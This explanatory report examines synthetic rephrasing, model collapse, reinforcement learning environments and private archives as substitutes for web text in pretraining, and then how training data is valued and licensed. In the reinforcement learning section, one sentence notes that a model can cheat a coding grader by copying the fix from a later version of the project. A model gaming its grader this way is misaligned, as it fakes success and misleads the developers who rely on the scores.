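The Chinese developer Moonshot described its rephrasing method in July 2025, in *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model with a trillion parameters. One pass through factual text is too little for a model to absorb the facts, but each further pass adds less. Moonshot therefore had a language model rewrite the text:

1. A program splits a long document into short pieces, because models tend to lose detail when they rewrite a long text in one go.
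2. The model rewrites the pieces in order, with the earlier ones as context, so that the result stays coherent.
3. The prompts ask for different styles and points of view but the same facts.
4. The program joins the pieces, and a check compares the meaning of each new passage with its source.

To test rewriting, Moonshot trained an early version of K2 on encyclopedia text in three ways and measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.76% after ten passes through the original text, 27.39% after ten passes through a single rewritten version, and 28.94% after one pass through each of ten rewritten versions. The first rewrite accounts for about 3.6 points of the 5.2-point gain, and the other nine for only 1.6. Moonshot rewrote each of its larger knowledge corpora at most twice.

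The rewriting model may have added a few facts of its own, but the gain probably comes mostly from easier learning, since the prompts and the check were both designed to keep the content unchanged. Moonshot also turned mathematical documents into study notes and translated some from other languages into English. It still considers factual errors in rewritten text an unsolved problem, especially for more varied sources.

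### BeyondWeb and the value of good source text

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, published a larger set of experiments in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* in August 2025. The paper introduces BeyondWeb, a collection of web pages that models have rewritten as questions and answers, lessons and denser prose. The company trained a model with 1 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each. BeyondWeb supplied 40% of the text, and the rest came from RedPajama, a lightly cleaned web corpus.

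The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7% on 14 tests, compared with 56.6% for one trained on RedPajama alone. It matched the RedPajama model's final score after 23.2 billion tokens, which the company reports as a 7.7-fold speedup in training. It also trained 2.7 times faster than a model whose synthetic data came from Nvidia's Nemotron-Synth, another collection of rewritten pages.

The factor of 7.7 overstates what rewriting achieves because some of the gain must come from choosing better pages. BeyondWeb's source pages were a selected part of DCLM's corpus, while RedPajama has had very little filtering. The factor of 2.7 is more informative because Nvidia also started from selected pages. Neither factor includes the compute used for rewriting. DatologyAI also has a commercial interest in showing that good curation is valuable and difficult.

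Smaller experiments separate the causes better. In these, the company trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each.

| Training text | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 billion web tokens, used twice | 45.5 |
| 20 billion different web tokens | 46.2 |
| 10 billion web tokens and a model's continuations of them | 46.2 |
| 10 billion good web tokens and rewritten poor pages | 48.6 |
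| 10 billion good web tokens and rewritten versions of the same pages | 49.2 |
| Web text and BeyondWeb | 50.4 |

Rewriting the same good pages helped much more than doubling the amount of different web text, so presentation mattered more than new content at this scale. Good source text still matters, but the effect was small. Rewritten good pages beat rewritten poor ones by only 0.6 points, even though the poor pages brought in new content.

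DatologyAI tried four rewriting models from different developers and found that the one with the lowest test scores produced the best training text. This suggests that rewriting doesn't work mainly by passing on the rewriting model's knowledge, since stronger models should then produce better text. Size mattered somewhat, as models trained on text from Llama models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters scored 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%, respectively.

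### How much human text the mixture needs

Independent experiments support rewriting but show that it works best alongside ordinary web text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Models trained only on rephrased pages learned no faster than those trained on web text. On larger datasets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster. The web text was unfiltered, so a good filter might have provided some of that gain more cheaply. The paper's projections also suggest that larger models benefit less from a high share of synthetic text, which is a reason for caution in applying these results to frontier models.

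At Hugging Face, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared ways to rewrite text more extensively in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They generated more than a trillion tokens and trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. The table shows the models' average scores on 12 tests. A model trained on DCLM's web text alone scored 13.77.

| Pages rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half web |
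|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Adding web text mainly restored scores on tests of language and everyday common sense. Rewriting a page does not always improve it, since only one of eight rewriting prompts from earlier work produced text that clearly beat DCLM's web text. The researchers also warn that part of the gain may come from rewritten text having the same format as the tests.

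Hugging Face found that the best share of rewritten text was between 60% and 80%, while Kang and colleagues found it was about 30%. The results may differ because Kang's team measured how well a model predicts human writing, and Hugging Face measured how well it answers test questions. The right share probably depends on which of these a developer cares about more.

Variety mattered more than neatness in model-generated training text. When Niklaus and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen 3 for maths problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with the same heading. Another model, SmolLM2, was much less tidy, and only 68% of its outputs in a smaller sample had complete solutions, but it produced better training text.

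Rewriting can also make discarded pages useful. In one comparison, replacing half of a model's high-quality web text with rewritten versions of pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had scored 0 or 1 raised the model's average score from 11.82 to 12.99. Rewriting good pages instead gave 14.30, so rewriting doesn't make poor pages as valuable as good ones, but it does increase the supply of usable text.

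*It's All Training* (2026) describes an extreme case, SYNTH, a corpus made entirely of synthetic text. Its developers started from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles, or some 80 million tokens, and had models turn them into nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. A model with 600 million parameters trained on this text described the subjects of the source articles more accurately than Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on about 36 trillion tokens. On average, the source article supported 41.7% of the facts given by the SYNTH-trained model, against 31.6% for Qwen.

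The largest SYNTH model did much worse on subjects outside those articles. It declined to answer on about 20% of subjects in its sources but 67% of subjects from other Wikipedia articles, and its precision when it did answer fell from 82% to 62%. A web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token declined on only 7% of the outside subjects, with a precision of 81%. Increasing the amount of text a thousandfold had not added the missing facts. SYNTH also scored 10.03 in Niklaus and colleagues' comparison, well below DCLM's 13.77.

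Rewriting text is now practical on the scale of a frontier corpus. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6.5 trillion tokens of the synthetic text DatologyAI prepared for Trinity Large came from rewriting web pages. However, a single finished model can't show how much the rewriting helped.

### Model collapse

The main objection to synthetic data is model collapse, in which models gradually get worse as each generation trains on text written by the previous one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) explains it as a progressive loss of information about the real data. Suppose a fact appears in one of every n documents. A random sample of n documents misses it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37% when n is large. If the next model trains only on that sample, a missing fact can't come back, so rare knowledge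 disappears first.

Whether this happens depends on what developers do with the old data. Suppose a "model" is just an estimate of an average, made from n real measurements with variance σ². Its expected squared error is σ²/n. If each new generation draws n values from the previous estimate and discards everything older, every generation adds another error of the same size. After T generations, the expected squared error is

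Tσ²/n

If each generation keeps all the earlier data as well, the t-th generation's new values make up only 1/t of the total, and the expected squared error is

(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²)

After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original if synthetic data replaces the earlier data, but 1.55 times if it accumulates beside the earlier data. With accumulation, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original, the limit that gives *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) its title. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise concludes that language models do not collapse when synthetic text is added to human text instead of replacing it. The human share still shrinks towards zero as synthetic text accumulates, so *Position* (2025) stresses that a fixed share of real data is sufficient to prevent collapse but not necessary.

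*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) disputes that mixing real and synthetic text is enough to prevent model collapse. In its simplified models, some error always remains unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing. For example, if a share p of the data is too high by an amount b, the estimated average settles at pb above the true average, however much data there is. The error can be greater in larger models when the synthetic text differs greatly from the real text.

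The two results make different assumptions about errors. Random sampling errors partly cancel as data accumulates, but consistent mistakes do not, so a developer who keeps all the human text is still at risk if the rewriting model always gets the same thing wrong. Synthetic text can also help in theory, and *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) derives conditions under which it reduces one part of a model's error.

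Larger experiments suggest that whether synthetic text helps or harms a model depends on the type of text. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rephrased pages. They projected that almost every mixture containing synthetic text would eventually reach a lower loss than unfiltered web text alone, contrary to the prediction that any synthetic text does harm. Textbooks that a model wrote from short outlines did worse, in roughly the way collapse theories predict, probably because the model had to rely on its own knowledge. This experiment covered only one generation of models, so it can't rule out slower damage over many generations, each training on a web that contains more of the previous one's writing.

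### Reinforcement learning environments

Models can also learn from their own attempts at a task. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe an environment as the software a model acts on and the actions available to it, such as running code or clicking buttons. A task adds an instruction and a grader. A model might have to repair a program so that its tests pass, or use a copy of Excel to build a summary table that matches a reference answer.

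Having a model attempt problems in an environment that grades the results adds information, because no web page records whether the model's new attempts worked. But a pass-or-fail grade provides at most one bit per attempt, and only about 0.14 bits on average if the model succeeds 2% of the time. Developers can get more from an environment by saving successful attempts and using them as ordinary training text.

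Mathematics and code came first because a program can easily check the results. *Data Science and Technology Towards AGI Part I* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in reinforcement learning from human preferences to problems with answers that fixed rules can verify. Maths problems often need no simulated software, and many software projects come with their own tests. But code can pass every test and still be poorly designed, and a model can cheat by looking up the fix in a later version of the project. Office tasks are harder to set up because they need realistic copies of business software, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that many of these copies are too buggy to be useful.

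Reinforcement learning still depends on a model pretrained on human text, since the usual methods compare several attempts at the same task and a model learns nothing if they all fail. With a success rate of p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of producing at least one success. At a success rate of 0.01%, that chance falls to 0.6%. Several interviewees wanted tasks on which a model already succeeds at least 2% to 3% of the time. An untrained model that picks at random from 100,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts on average. Training on easier tasks can gradually bring harder ones within reach, but pretraining has to provide the starting point. *Kimi K2* likewise describes pretraining as the source of broad knowledge and later training as the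 stage that turns this knowledge into action.

The supply of tasks is limited too. DePue points out that the early maths and coding tasks were also available online, and says that hard tasks are running short. A reader of the essay suggested simulating physical and biological systems to produce new data, but noted that this works only for systems that scientists understand well enough to model, which do not yet include much of what happens inside a cell.

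### Private archives and experts

Much useful knowledge was never on the web. DePue calls it the internet's "dark matter", meaning practical know-how and undocumented procedures that exist only inside organisations, in the physical world or in people's heads. DePue believes that today's models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if they had equally good data for those tasks. This claim is plausible but untested.

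Private archives contain the part of this knowledge that somebody wrote down. IFP's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025) disputes the claim that training data has peaked, because these archives are far larger than the training sets developers have disclosed, which are only a few hundred terabytes. But size alone is a poor measure of how much of an archive would teach a model anything new. Some of the material is also disappearing, so DePue wants important companies to stop deleting old records, even before anyone offers to buy them.

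A small collection of specialist text can be useful when it is rephrased. SYNTH adapted its 600-million-parameter model to telecommunications with about 93 million tokens of technical standards and Wikipedia articles, expanded to 460 million by rephrasing. The model's accuracy on a telecommunications test rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. On a separate set of 50 questions, graded by a language model, the original model scored 27.8 out of 100. Training on rewritten Wikipedia articles raised this to 58.7, and adding the standards raised it to 67.8. Most of this gain therefore came from general reference articles, but the standards added something those articles lacked. The standards are public, so the result is only indirect evidence about private archives.

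Experts can write down knowledge that no archive contains, and developers can direct them to the subjects where a model is weak. Experts already write many of the hard tasks for reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it easier to recruit experts than to manage them and check their work. One worried that contractors were using language models, in which case a developer would pay for expert knowledge and receive synthetic text. Good commissioned text is also too scarce to match the volume of the web, so it is best used as task material, as a source for rephrasing, or in the last part of pretraining, where Wang and colleagues found that higher-quality text worked best.

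### Which functions of web text they can take over

| Substitute | Breadth of fact | Language | Rare knowledge | Problem-solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased text | Only what the source and rewriting model contain | Partly, best mixed with human text | Easier to learn, if the source contains it | Explanations and worked solutions |
| Reinforcement learning environments | Very little | Very little | Very little | Strong where a program can check the result |
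| Private archives | New facts, mostly in particular fields | Yes, if large and varied | Yes, if somebody wrote it down | Some, if the records show how people worked |
| Commissioned text | Too little text | Too little text | Yes, including unwritten know-how | Hard tasks and expert solutions |

The wide range of facts in human web text is the hardest thing to replace. Rephrasing can supply much of a corpus's volume, but the facts still have to come from a source, and SYNTH shows that a narrow source limits their range. Rewritten text can partly replace human text for teaching language, though models do better on everyday common sense when they also train on ordinary human writing.

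Archives and experts can add rare knowledge that the web never had, but only one field at a time. Problem-solving in mathematics and code depends least on further web text, because a pretrained model can keep improving by attempting problems and having its answers graded. In fields without a reliable grader, the model still needs examples of how people solved similar problems.

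## What a body of text is worth to a model

A developer has no reason to pay more for an archive than an equally good substitute would cost, so the substitutes limit what human text can be worth. The argument that data decides the race also assumes that developers can measure that worth. People use the word for at least four different quantities:

- **Total value** is what a model gains from all its training text together.
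- **Marginal value** is what it gains from one more source, given everything else it trains on.
- **Replacement cost** is what it would cost to have people write the text again.
- **Market price** is what a developer actually pays the owner.

The same book can have a marginal value too small to measure, a replacement cost of a few hundred dollars, and a market price of several thousand. Much of the disagreement about what AI companies owe writers comes from comparing one of these quantities with another.

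### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Let v(S) be the score of a model trained on a set of sources S, and let N be the set of all n sources a developer has. The leave-one-out value of source i is the drop in score when the developer removes only that source:

v(N) − v(N without i)

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is an average. Add the sources one at a time, note how much the score rises when source i arrives, and average that rise over every possible order. In symbols,

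φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of sources in it.

Suppose a model scores 50 without an encyclopedia and 60 with one. The developer has two nearly identical encyclopedias, so the score with both is still 60. Removing either one leaves the score at 60, so each has a leave-one-out value of 0. The Shapley value averages what an encyclopedia adds over the two orders in which they could be added. An encyclopedia adds 10 points if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 5. Removing both would lower the score by 10 points, which is the sum of the two Shapley values, while the leave-one-out values sum to 0.

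Sources can also depend on each other. A model might learn to translate from a book in a rare language and its only English translation, but not from either text alone. If the pair adds 10 points, each text has a leave-one-out value of 10, so the two values add up to twice the actual gain. Each text's Shapley value is again 5, although either owner could now eliminate the gain by refusing to take part, which the owner of an encyclopedia could not do. Shapley values are therefore a reasonable way to divide money a developer has already agreed to pay, but a poor guide to what an owner can demand.

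A model needs both text and computing power, so crediting all its earnings to the text would count some of the same money twice if computing power were also credited.

Both values are hard to measure. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) explains that a leave-one-out value requires retraining the model, and an exact Shapley value requires training it on every possible combination of sources. With 20 sources, that is more than a million models. Methods that need less compute estimate how each document affects the model's loss from a single training run, but loss doesn't reliably predict test scores. The removal experiments below therefore all concern large groups of documents.

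### The cost of writing it all again

Replacement cost is much easier to calculate. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated it for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, without stopping to think, research or edit, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word. At this rate, the 33 trillion tokens behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost about $53 billion.

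They compared these figures with estimates of what each model cost to train, counting hardware, energy and, for some models, staff pay. The text would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, well above that range. For eight of ten companies, the text behind one recent model would have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue, and for three of them it would have exceeded annual revenue.

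The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* comes to $85,560 at these rates, which are deliberately low. Its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing. On the other hand, the ratio depends partly on the developer's training costs. If a better method halves those costs, the ratio doubles with no additional text.

Replacement cost is a poor measure of what the text is worth to a developer. Two near-identical encyclopedias cost the same to write, even though the second adds nothing to the model, and a page of spam costs as much as an equally long page of a textbook. DCLM's near-match with Llama 3 8B suggests that an equally useful corpus might need far fewer words.

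The cost of replacing a body of text isn't automatically what AI developers owe the people who wrote it. People wrote most of the web for reasons other than training models, and employers, readers or advertisers have already paid many of them. Training a model on a page also doesn't use the page up.

Kandpal and Raffel answer only part of this objection. They acknowledge other ways to value text, such as its market price or the benefits it brings, and say they chose cost because they wanted to estimate what writers are owed. They also describe a software engineer who learns from a free blog post, wins a promotion and owes the blogger nothing. They don't rebut that comparison directly, but argue that it is unfair to build lucrative products on so much unpaid work without the writers' consent.

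They suggest studying remedies that include a share of the model's revenue and payments that vary with each text's usefulness. Both would tie payment to value instead of writing time, so in suggesting them they concede much of the objection. The estimate seems most useful as a measure of the free subsidy that DePue describes.

### What happens when websites opt out

Fan and colleagues measured the marginal value of text from websites whose owners block AI crawlers by listing them in a file called robots.txt. They took the FineWeb-Edu corpus and removed every document from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the number of tokens by 8%. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. For a third model, they also removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, which cut about another 4% of the tokens.

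| Training text | Average score on ten tests (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5 |
| Without sites that block AI crawlers | 42.8 |
| Without those sites or any listed news publisher | 42.6 |

The model trained without the blocked sites did slightly better, but the difference is almost certainly noise. Its lead comes entirely from Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the model trained on everything is ahead by about 0.3 points. The blocked sites made no clear difference to general knowledge.

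One reason is that other sites republish the same material. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a long verbatim passage with a *New York Times* page, and 0.267% still did after the removal. As with the encyclopedias, partial copies of the newspaper's articles remained on sites it didn't control. Other people also report the same facts in their own words. Removing all the listed news sites didn't lower scores on questions about recent or political facts.

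The model trained without blocked sites did worse on facts that usually appear in tables or lists and was easier to mislead with falsified claims. It also answered 27.5% of questions about *New York Times* articles correctly, compared with 28.9% for the model trained with those sites.

Blocked pages made the clearest difference in medicine. The team trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that allowed crawling, then on 100 billion more, with or without medical pages from blocked sites. The medical pages raised the model's score from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions drawn from biomedical papers, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a set of health and science claims. Blocked news pages and blocked mathematics and science pages brought no consistent gain. Specialist publishers are apparently harder to replace than newspapers.

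The experiment probably understates what a frontier developer would lose. The corpus was so large that each model trained on only a small part of it, so the removal changed the mix of training text but not the amount. A developer that already uses nearly all the good text it can find would also have less text to train on. Fan and colleagues also say they don't know whether the gap would grow with larger models.

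### Norway's books and newspapers

To help it design a payment scheme for authors, the Norwegian government ordered a similar study, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had access to the National Library of Norway's digital collection, which covers almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. They trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each and tested them on 28 tasks in Norwegian.

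The base corpus had 40 billion words of web text, code, public documents and out-of-copyright works. The extended corpus added books and newspapers that publishers control, bringing the total to 82 billion words. To compare kinds of text, the team continued training the base model on selected parts of the publishers' material.

| Text added to the base corpus | Average change in score |
|---|---|
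| All books and newspapers (the extended corpus) | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | −1.40% |

Newspapers and nonfiction books overlap a great deal. Their separate gains add up to 9.59%, but together they bring only 6.52%. If those are the only two sources, nonfiction books have a leave-one-out value of 0.15 points, because newspapers alone achieve 6.37%. Their Shapley value is about 1.7 points, the average of what they add on their own (3.22) and what they add to newspapers (0.15). Newspapers have a leave-one-out value of 3.3 and a Shapley value of 4.8. An author of nonfiction could therefore claim more than ten times as much under the Shapley method as under leave-one-out.

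These figures are less precise than they look. The extended corpus is twice the size of the base corpus, so its gain reflects both more text and better text. The models used to test each kind of text also had about 16% more training than the base model. Fiction did make the model's writing more varied, and the researchers say they need better tests of creative writing before judging its value.

The advantage of the publishers' text almost disappeared when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mostly on English text. They suggest that extra text may add less to a model already trained on a lot of text, or that Mistral's developers may have trained it on similar material. In both cases, the value of the Norwegian text depends on what the buyer's model has already been trained on.

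The project also led to an unplanned removal experiment. After seeing the results, some owners objected to the release of models trained on their newspapers. The team removed about a billion words and trained new models, which performed as well as the originals.

### What models remember from pirated books

Removal experiments are too expensive to run on commercial models, so Jia and Nagaraj (2025) used a natural experiment in *Cloze Encounters*. Books3 is a collection of about 195,000 pirated books that a programmer put online for training language models. The researchers took 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, and picked up to 100 short passages from each. They hid a name in every passage and tested whether six commercial and open-weight models could fill it in. People score close to zero on this task, so a right answer suggests that the model was trained on the text or something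 close to it.

Books in Books3 may be more famous than others, which would make models more accurate about them even if the collection didn't include them. To allow for this, the researchers used publication years. Most of the collection dates from a fairly short period, probably because the pirate library behind it was most active then. The researchers used each year's share of Books3 to predict whether a book was in the collection, and compared models' accuracy using only that prediction.

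Inclusion raised accuracy by 23% for GPT-3.5 and 21% for GPT-4o, and by 7% to 9% for Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It made no measurable difference to the 8-billion-parameter version. The gains were larger for less popular books. This fits the encyclopedia example, since the web has fewer summaries of obscure books and fewer quotations from them.

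Matthew Sag argues in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that the gains are an artifact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points from a base of about 11%, so the gain sounds larger when expressed as a percentage of that base. Filling in a character's name also tests memory of one book, which a model could gain without getting better at anything a customer would pay for. The method also depends on publication year affecting accuracy only through Books3, but books from some years may have more written about them online. The study provides fairly good evidence that models retain traces of individual books, but only weak evidence of what those books are worth.

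### One book and a whole library

Thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, and the value of a single book became an issue in the case. According to Futurism's *Book Worms*, an expert witness for Meta said that one book changed a model's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06%, which was indistinguishable from noise. Meta's lawyers argued that no individual work by the authors therefore had any economic value as training data.

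Meta employees thought books, taken together, were very valuable training data. The order in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025) quotes one employee calling them the "best resources we can think of". Another wanted book data as soon as possible, and Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Books are well written and stay coherent over hundreds of pages, which helps a model learn to handle long texts.

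The expert's figure and the employees' enthusiasm are compatible. Suppose the 195,000 books in Books3 together raise a model's scores by 10%. Each book then adds about 0.00005% on average, less than a thousandth of the 0.06% limit the expert reported. A test of a single book that can only detect changes of 0.06% therefore can't show whether the whole collection is valuable.

The data term of the Chinchilla scaling law, 411/D^0.28, shows how quickly small losses add up. The table starts from a corpus of 15 trillion tokens and holds model size fixed.

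| Text removed | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|
| One book of 100,000 tokens | 0.00000000016 |
| 10% of the corpus | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.018 |
| 90% | 0.076 |
| 99.9% | 0.50 |

For comparison, the formula's predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is about 0.057.

The corpus is as large as 150 million such books. If a developer paid each owner for the loss that removing only their book would cause, the payments would cover a total loss of about 0.024. Removing 99.9% of the books would cause 21 times that loss. The books provide the rest of the value jointly, and the developer would keep all of it under these leave-one-out payments.

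The formula treats all text as equally good and ignores repetition, which would reduce the effect of smaller losses especially. A developer that lost a tenth of its corpus could make up for nearly all of the loss by repeating some of the remaining text, but this would not work after a loss of 99.9%, because repeated text stops helping after a limited number of passes.

### Owners alone and together

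An owner who negotiates alone can threaten to withdraw only one source. If one encyclopedia's publisher asks for payment, the developer can use the other encyclopedia instead, and the two publishers can undercut each other until the price is close to zero. If they sell together, the developer must either pay or lose 10 points, so they can ask for up to what those points are worth.

A group gains this power only if it also controls the substitutes. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that even 1,158 news publishers acting together would have little power over a developer that wants general knowledge, because so many other sites repeat the news. A much smaller group of medical publishers might have more. Newspapers are also in a stronger position when a developer wants their exact articles or today's news, but these experiments did not measure the value of either.

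Owners of books face practical obstacles too. When Meta tried to license books, it found that authors, rather than publishers, usually held the necessary rights, and that no organisation licensed those rights collectively. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) examines 24 major data deals, only seven of which paid the people who had created the material. Individual creators have too little to sell to interest an AI company, so publishers and platforms combine their work and usually keep the money. At the French newspaper *Le Monde*, however, journalists used their union to secure a quarter of the revenue.

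Data is non-rival, meaning that many developers can use the same text without using it up, so an owner can sell it several times. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that the value of data varies with what each buyer already has and how they plan to use it. An archive of medical journals might be worth a great deal to one company and nothing to a rival that already has a similar one, so a body of text has no single value.

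### More compute makes text more valuable

The value of extra text also depends on how much compute a developer has. Under Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a developer with 10²¹ FLOP needs only about 58 billion tokens. If it already has DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens of strictly filtered web text, another 3.8 trillion of the same quality are worth nothing to it.

Suppose a developer with 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the estimated budget of GPT-6 Astra, goes through its text only once and spends the rest of its budget on a larger model. According to the Chinchilla formula, doubling the corpus from 3.8 trillion to 7.6 trillion tokens would lower the loss by about 0.019 without extra compute. Without the new text, even an infinitely large model would lower the loss by only 0.009. A real developer would repeat the text several times, which narrows the difference, but extra text is still clearly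 worth more to a company with this much compute.

Experiments weakly support this. Books3 made a difference to the larger Llama model but not to the smaller one. The blocked medical pages helped the model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens in total, but had no clear effect on one trained on 100 billion. In the Norwegian study, however, the model with more earlier training gained less from new text. More compute seems to raise the value of text that differs from what a developer already has, and a larger existing corpus seems to make similar text less valuable.

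The financial value of a small improvement grows with the business that depends on it, much as DePue predicts. Meta estimated that generative AI would bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025, and $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over ten years. A source that raised revenue by 0.01% would have been worth $200,000 to $300,000 in 2025, and would be worth $46 million to $140 million over the ten years if later models still needed it.

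## What AI companies pay for data

Most data deals are private, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas have collected the known ones from announcements, company filings and press reports. AI companies pay per item, per use or a fixed fee, and they also commission data. Sometimes they pay with a service instead of money.

| Method | Example | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per item | HarperCollins nonfiction books for Microsoft | November 2024 | About $5,000 a title |
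| Fixed-fee licence | Reddit posts for Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| Fixed-fee licence | News Corp's archive and articles for OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million for five years |
| Commissioned work | Expert-written material from Mercor for several AI companies | September 2025 | $450 million a year across all customers |
| Pay-per-use | Publishers' articles for Yahoo's AI search engine | November 2026 | A fee tied to revenue, divided by use |
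| Exchange for a service | Yelp's content for OpenAI | By September 2026 | Includes a button that sends customers to Yelp |

Books, pictures and videos are easy to count, so they suit pricing by the item. Microsoft pays HarperCollins $5,000 a book, which the publisher splits equally with the author, and the licence limits how much of a book Microsoft's products may repeat word for word. The image library Freepik sold about 200 million pictures in 2024 for two to four cents each, and AI companies have paid video makers $1 to $4 a minute for unpublished footage.

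Most large purchases of existing text are fixed-fee licences. Google's licence gives it continuing access to Reddit posts for both search and training. OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for OpenAI's services, which makes it harder for News Corp to switch to another supplier. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the News Corp licence as exclusive, but Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that Meta signed a similar one with News Corp in 2026, for up to $50 million a year.

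Developers have to pay people to create training material that doesn't exist yet. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 for one reinforcement learning task, so the price of licensing one HarperCollins book would buy between 2 and 25 tasks. The software a model trains in costs extra, at about $20,000 for a copy of a website and perhaps $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. The company Mechanize estimates that training on a single task takes about $2,400 of compute, so a bad task can waste more money in compute than the developer paid for the task itself.

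Exclusive rights to tasks and environments cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* counts five companies at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025. A vendor could therefore earn roughly the exclusive price by selling non-exclusive rights to all five, and vendors may set the exclusive price on that basis.

Pay-per-use licensing is newer. In September 2025, a group of publishers and technology companies launched Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which lets a website state its terms in its robots.txt file. A site can charge for each crawl or each time an AI company uses the site's content to generate a response, according to Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*.

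People also supply data in return for free services. Reddit's users gave the company rights to their posts by accepting its terms of service, and Reddit later sold Google access to them. Yelp made a more deliberate exchange with OpenAI. A ChatGPT user who asks for a plumber can request a quote through Yelp within the answer, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

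### Training or today's news

A training licence lets a developer use text to adjust a model's parameters. Other licences cover only retrieval and display, in which an AI product looks up an article when a user asks a question, passes it to the model and shows a summary or quotation. This improves the answer but leaves the model unchanged, so only training licences directly support the argument that data decides who builds the best models. The new deals of autumn 2026 seem to cover mostly retrieval and display.

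Anthropic signed its first paid licence with a digital news publisher, the Associated Press (AP), just before the American midterm elections on 3 November. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, draws on an Adweek report that cites two unnamed people. The deal covered polling data, which Claude used on election night in answers credited to the AP. Neither side disclosed the price. Adweek did not report that the deal included the AP's archive, and there is no sign that it covers training. The AP's 2023 agreement with OpenAI did cover the archive.

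Meta's multi-year deal with Condé Nast is harder to classify, because retrieval is probably its main purpose but nobody has publicly ruled out training. Davies reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Condé Nast's former chief executive revealed the deal at an internal meeting. Davies connects Meta's publishing deals mainly with its AI assistant, which needs current material to answer questions about local news, sport and politics. Meta's other publishing partners have disclosed little about their terms, though one, People Inc., calls its licence an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", which could include training.

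Yahoo is clearly licensing content for AI answers rather than for training. It is the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective (formerly the RSL Collective), a nonprofit with more than 3,000 members. Schwartz (2026) reports in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* that Yahoo will pay for content its search engine, Scout, uses in AI responses. Scout runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude, according to Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026), so Yahoo has little need for training text for Scout.

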